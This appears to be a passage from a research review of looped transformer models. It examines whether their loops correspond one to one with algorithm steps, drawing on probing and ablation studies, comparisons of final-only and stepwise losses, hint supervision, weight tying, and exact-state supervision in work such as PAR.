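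It doesn't follow that HRM ignores those constraints. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with a state of two numbers that stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a state stores y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads y from the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second number. If later layers use the second number, the answer doesn't change, even though the model needs y. If they use the first, the answer is wrong, even though y is still in the state. Neither result shows whether the model could answer correctly without y.

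Jiang found such copies in real networks. After Jiang removed a direction that had given a perfect reading of bracket depth, a newly trained probe was again perfect. On parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it. Jiang then kept training probes and removing their directions until no probe beat chance or a fixed number of directions had been removed. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent, so the models did need values that had looked irrelevant.

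None of Jiang's networks loops over its layers, so the reversal may not carry over to HRM. But Rodrigues and Kang's probe results weakly suggest the same redundancy. For some maze features, probes from different training runs reached 83 to 85 percent accuracy with almost perpendicular directions, so deleting one direction would leave the others largely intact. A fair test on HRM would remove every readable direction, confirm with a new probe that nothing is left, and repeat the removal at each loop so that the model can't rebuild the value.

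Removing a single direction sometimes has a large effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in an ordinary language model, doing so changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements, compared with 0.7 percent for removing a small set of random features. By Jiang's argument, this shows that the model relies on that direction, but the information could still be available elsewhere.

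One can also replace a direction's content instead of deleting it. Merin did this in Ouro-1.4B for an intermediate sum that the model never writes out, after excluding directions that only copy the numbers in the question. The replacement changed the answer in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for random directions. This difference falls between the thresholds Merin had set, which were at least 10 percentage points to call a value used and less than 2 to call it unused, so the result does not show whether Ouro uses the sum at the tested position.

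## Why loops and algorithm steps rarely match one to one

A model can use intermediate results without producing exactly one per loop. Most of the trained models examined so far don't perform one algorithm step per loop, and a loss that depends only on the final answer doesn't reward them for doing so.

### Two programs with the same loss

Suppose a block can do up to two lookups per loop and runs eight times on an eight-hop walk. With one set of weights, it could follow one link per loop and reach the answer after loop 8. With another, it could follow two links per loop, reach the answer after loop 4 and keep it unchanged for the remaining loops. Either way, the block holds the right node after loop 8.

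If training grades only the last output, it minimizes

loss = −log p(node of hop 8 | h(8))

The earlier states affect this formula only through h(8), so both programs have the same loss if they end with the same confidence in the right node. Adding shorter walks to the training data doesn't separate them, because both programs finish a three-hop walk well before loop 8 and then wait. Wu and colleagues therefore say that such an objective can leave the path underdetermined.

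Equal loss doesn't make the two programs equally likely, since one may be easier to find from random starting weights. Training does find both, though. Of Wu and colleagues' twelve eight-loop ring models, five learned the first program and two learned the second. A tight loop budget can rule out programs that are too slow, but not ones that finish early. This helps explain why the budget sets the speed in running products.

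Weight sharing doesn't force equal steps either. The block computes the same function in every loop, but its effect depends on the state it receives. On a three-hop walk, the second program moves two nodes, then one, then none. In the steering experiments on trained models, changing the state made a frozen block attend to a different link. A model that runs eight loops on every query also can't move equally far in each loop and still end at the right node for walks of different lengths. One hop per loop would finish an eight-hop walk but overshoot a three-hop walk by five nodes.

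### Changing only the loss

To see how much the loss matters, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models on ten-node graphs. Both models in a pair started from the same weights, saw the same training data in the same order, and looped a two-layer block eight times. Every query asked for eight hops. Write ℓ(t) for the loss on predicting the node of hop t after loop t. The two objectives were

final-only loss = ℓ(8)

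stepwise loss = ℓ(8) + [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(7)] / 7

Wu and colleagues then ran both kinds of model for a ninth loop, one more than in training. All five final-only models stayed on the answer, and all five stepwise models moved on to the next node. Training never required the stepwise models to learn to stop, because every query had the same number of hops and every run ended at the eighth loop.

The final-only models also had no training on a ninth loop, but they kept their answers there, probably because they had reached them before loop 8 and had to keep them until then. The models that Zhou and colleagues graded only on the last position finished exactly on time and began to lose their answers one loop later.

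Next, Wu and colleagues froze the models and fitted linear maps to the state before the ninth loop, as in their steering experiments. The target for each map was either to stay, move one hop, or move two hops.

| Training | Stay | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-only | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Stepwise | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

The final-only model did better at two hops in every pair, although its accuracy ranged from 29 to 66 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the maps can only trigger operations the block has already learned. Stepwise training taught the block to do one hop reliably, but apparently little else. Wu and colleagues did not correct for the stepwise loss being larger in total, but this probably matters little because their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels differences in overall gradient size. A more serious limitation is that they tried only one kind of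 map, so a different intervention might still get a stepwise model to do two hops.

Massoli and colleagues trained fact-recall models in two ways. When the loss was applied to every loop, nearly everything was readable after one loop. When it was applied only to the last loop, the models needed between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to reach 95 percent of their final score. The final scores under the two kinds of training differed by less than 0.011 bits, so they are almost no help in determining when the model found the answer.

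### Deleting antonyms with Ouro

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Ouro with a puzzle made of twelve antonym pairs. Each step deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms and closes the gap. In "hot near far cold open closed", the first step deletes "near far", the second deletes "hot cold", and the third deletes "open closed".

One copy of Ouro had to name the first deleted pair after loop 1, the second after loop 2, and so on up to loop 4, and it learned to make one deletion per loop. The other copy had to answer a question about one of the first four deletions and was scored only on its output after loop 4. It was already right on 255 of 256 questions after loop 3, including 63 of 64 about the fourth deletion, so it wasn't making one deletion per loop.

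Instead of deleting pairs, the model may have looked up all the antonyms in parallel and then counted. This could work if the pairs are nested like brackets, as in the example, because the third pair to be deleted is then the third word whose antonym has already appeared, together with that antonym. Wu and colleagues didn't look for this method, but it would explain what happened next.

They froze both copies and fitted a map to each, using questions about deletions one to eight but running only four loops. On deletions five to eight, the final-only copy scored 98.0 percent and the stepwise copy 7.8 percent. Both scored zero without a map. A model that makes one deletion per loop can make only four deletions in four loops, but counting to eight need not take more loops than counting to four.

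The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stepwise copy. Its training prompts always specified four deletions, so before the map was fitted, its training had not required it to use the number in the question. Wu and colleagues also trained only one model with each loss.

### Early deadlines in an untied model

A training loss can spread an algorithm's steps across layers without specifying what each step should be. At the higher learning rate, the untied 32-layer model of Sesodia and colleagues never solved the ring puzzle. When they also applied the loss to its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, it succeeded in two runs out of five. The targets at those layers were the final answers, not the intermediate nodes.

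The four nodes of a four-hop walk became readable at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24 in one successful run, and at layers 16, 17, 20 and 28 in the other. At the lower learning rate and without the extra losses, the untied model did nearly the whole walk in its last eight layers. The change probably happened because training included short walks. A one-hop query can be answered correctly by layer 8, so requiring an early answer rewards a model for starting early. The steps are still uneven, and the second run answered only 86 percent of the queries correctly.

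### Algorithm learners with and without hints

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning have studied this question for longer. They train networks to carry out textbook algorithms, usually by applying one graph network repeatedly, which is another kind of looped model. Their standard benchmark, CLRS, supplies the algorithm's state after every step as extra training targets, called hints.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compares networks trained on insertion sort with and without hints. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and moves each to its place among those already sorted. On lists of 64 items, the network without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, so it seemed to place many items in parallel. The network with hints kept some of the sequential order. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue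 that following a sequential algorithm can be a poor use of a network that can process everything at once. Their best network without hints scored 98.7 percent on sorting, up from an earlier record of 95.2. They also made other improvements, including a term that encourages the same internal states for lists with the same relative order, so the gain can't be attributed to removing hints alone.

Training with hints doesn't guarantee that a network learns a step-by-step method, because it can learn to produce the output without learning to predict the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS network with hints and applied its output decoder after every step. Of 64 lists of 16 items, 13 were fully sorted at step 3 and 32 at step 4, whereas real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. Over 1,000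 training steps, the loss on the output dropped quickly but the loss on the hints hardly fell. The training run was short, and the network might have followed the hints better with more training.

Even a good fit to the hints may hold only within the training range. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a graph-search network that matches every hint but, on graphs outside that range, marks nodes as reached before the search gets to them.

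### Revealing the input one token at a time

Another way to impose a serial method is to hide the later input from the model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they calibrated convergence time. With input streamed this way, the model handled parity inputs four times as long as those in training.

The same schedule failed on running products of permutations of five objects. Neither the A5 nor the S5 models got beyond trivial positions, even when Zhang and colleagues graded the visible part of the sequence after every loop. The A5 failure is more informative, because some models learn A5 without special preparation when they can see the whole sequence from the start. This suggests that models learn a serial method more easily when they can go through non-serial stages during training, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain in detail what goes wrong.

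### From tied to untied weights

Zhang and colleagues also argue that weight sharing causes trained models to use a serial pass rather than a parallel scan. To isolate its effect, they built models with 12 layer evaluations and varied the number of separate sets of weights. One set gives a fully looped model, and 12 sets give an ordinary transformer. The table shows the share of correct answers on 64-position inputs, averaged over three runs.

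| Separate sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, same width | .21 | .27 | .30 | .30 | .32 | .26 |
| S4, same number of parameters | .21 | .28 | .27 | .25 | .25 | .15 |
| A5, same width | .10 | .23 | .17 | .25 | .23 | .15 |
| A5, same number of parameters | .10 | .15 | .05 | .05 | .05 | .05 |

With equal parameter counts, the fully untied model does worst on S4, and every model with three or more sets of weights fails on A5. An A5 score of .05 is about what a model would get by solving two positions and guessing the rest. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that reusing weights helps a model learn.

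The equal-width rows show the opposite, with the fully looped model last in both. Holding the parameter count equal also makes the untied models much narrower, and narrow models had trouble learning large tables of pairs even when looped. So the ladder doesn't cleanly separate the effect of sharing from that of width. It also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show which algorithm any of these models uses. The evidence that untied models tend to use a scan comes from other studies, such as the one on Pythia, which was too shallow for a serial pass at one position per layer.

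### Supervising the exact state

The most direct way to get one step per loop is to train for it, as Shapiro did. This pattern carried over to somewhat longer chains. For supervised depths from 4 to 12 steps, the model stayed reliable up to about 1.5 times the supervised depth.

*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reached much further. It converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, into a looped model that tracks five objects in five boxes. Each move either swaps two objects or changes nothing. The model runs one loop per move, and after loop k it has to predict the state after k moves. Training scores the predictions from up to the last eight loops.

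PAR also rescales the state s(k) of every token after each loop, so that its root-mean-square size stays what it was after the first:

s(k) ← s(k) · rms(s(1)) / rms(s(k))

The targets define what each state should mean but don't constrain its size, and a small drift in size can add up over hundreds of loops. The table shows the reach of models trained on up to 16 moves. Reach is the number of moves, relative to the training maximum, at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and perfect accuracy. The tests couldn't measure a reach above 16.

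| Target | Size left free | Size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| State after k moves, at loop k | below 2.2× | 16× |
| Final answer, at the last loop | 1.5× | from below 1× to 8×, depending on the run |

Neither change reliably achieves much without the other. Requiring the final answer after every loop, before the model can have worked it out, gave a reach of only about 2×. In a stricter test, a model trained on up to 32 moves got all five boxes right after 512 moves in 95.5 percent of sequences. The same language model, trained to write out every state as text, did so in 0.8 percent.

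This success is consistent with the S5 failures of Zhang and colleagues because their models had to learn 14,400 combinations, while this task has only 1,320 (120 arrangements times 11 possible moves). The method isn't fully reliable, though. On three larger versions of Qwen2.5, the best run was perfect at 16 times the training length, but the averages over three runs were between 58 and 81 percent.

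PAR can also work without labels for the intermediate states. The first five moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the model's own answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for loop 5. With only final answers as labels, this method reached 85 percent at 256 moves, but it still imposes one move per loop.

Supervising exact states seems to help much less in ordinary transformers. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained models on one to four folds of a sheet of paper and tested them on five to eight. Supervising the exact state after each fold raised accuracy only from 2.1 to 2.6 percent. Changing how the model encodes token positions raised accuracy to 65.1 percent without state supervision and 66.7 percent with it. With the new encoding, state supervision added 8.2 points in their largest model, so it may matter more at scale.

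Mylonas and Spyropoulos went furthest in enforcing exactness. After every step, their second sorting network replaces each item's internal state with one of six permitted codes, such as "left element of the current comparison". Only these codes and the numbers being sorted carry over to the next step. Trained only on lists of 16, the network sorted every test list of 128 correctly. But they also gave it the result of each comparison and trained it to recognize when an insertion was complete. Without that last signal, it sorted no lists, even of 16. Much of the algorithm was therefore built into the design before training.

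### Is one step per loop the right standard?

Whether loops match algorithm steps one to one depends partly on how the person describing the algorithm divides it into steps. Suppose a model walks the ring two hops per loop, following one link per hop. Each loop then performs two steps if a step is one hop, but the match is one to one if a step is two hops.

The objection is right about whether a model runs the algorithm at all. A model does if the intermediate results appear in order and later computation depends on them. But there must be a limit on how a step can be redefined, or a model that jumps directly to the answer would count as taking eight steps in one loop. One can use short walks to fix the number of steps per loop, then check whether longer walks take proportionally more loops, which a shortcut would not need.

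Some uses need a stricter match. Choosing the number of loops for a longer problem requires a constant number of steps per loop, but any constant will do. Reading a particular step from the loop number requires knowing the whole schedule of which steps happen in which loop. Without it, an overseer who looks at the state after loop 3 may see the second hop on one prompt and the fourth on another, and would first have to work out which. Someone who wants to correct a value partway through a run has the same problem. PAR's loss also needs a schedule fixed in advance, although it allows any constant number of steps per loop.

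However, reasoning steps can be readable without being tied to particular loops. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), each step has its own block of positions, and the training loss is computed on all the blocks together after the last loop. An overseer could then find a step by its position, without knowing which loop produced it.

Forcing one step per loop can reduce accuracy when there are fewer loops than steps, as the 7.8 percent on later antonym deletions suggests. It can also leave a model unable to stop. The stepwise graph models and Shapiro's both continued past their answers, and PAR's answers become unreliable a few loops after the last move. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by training the model to signal when it had finished. This gave 92.9 percent at 512 moves, compared with 93.2 percent when they supplied the exact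 number of loops.

On long chains of dependent moves, using exactly one loop per move has so far helped models handle longer chains, and this benefit has outweighed the drawbacks. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 512 moves take 512 loops. A parallel scan could in principle combine them in about nine, if a model could be trained to do this.
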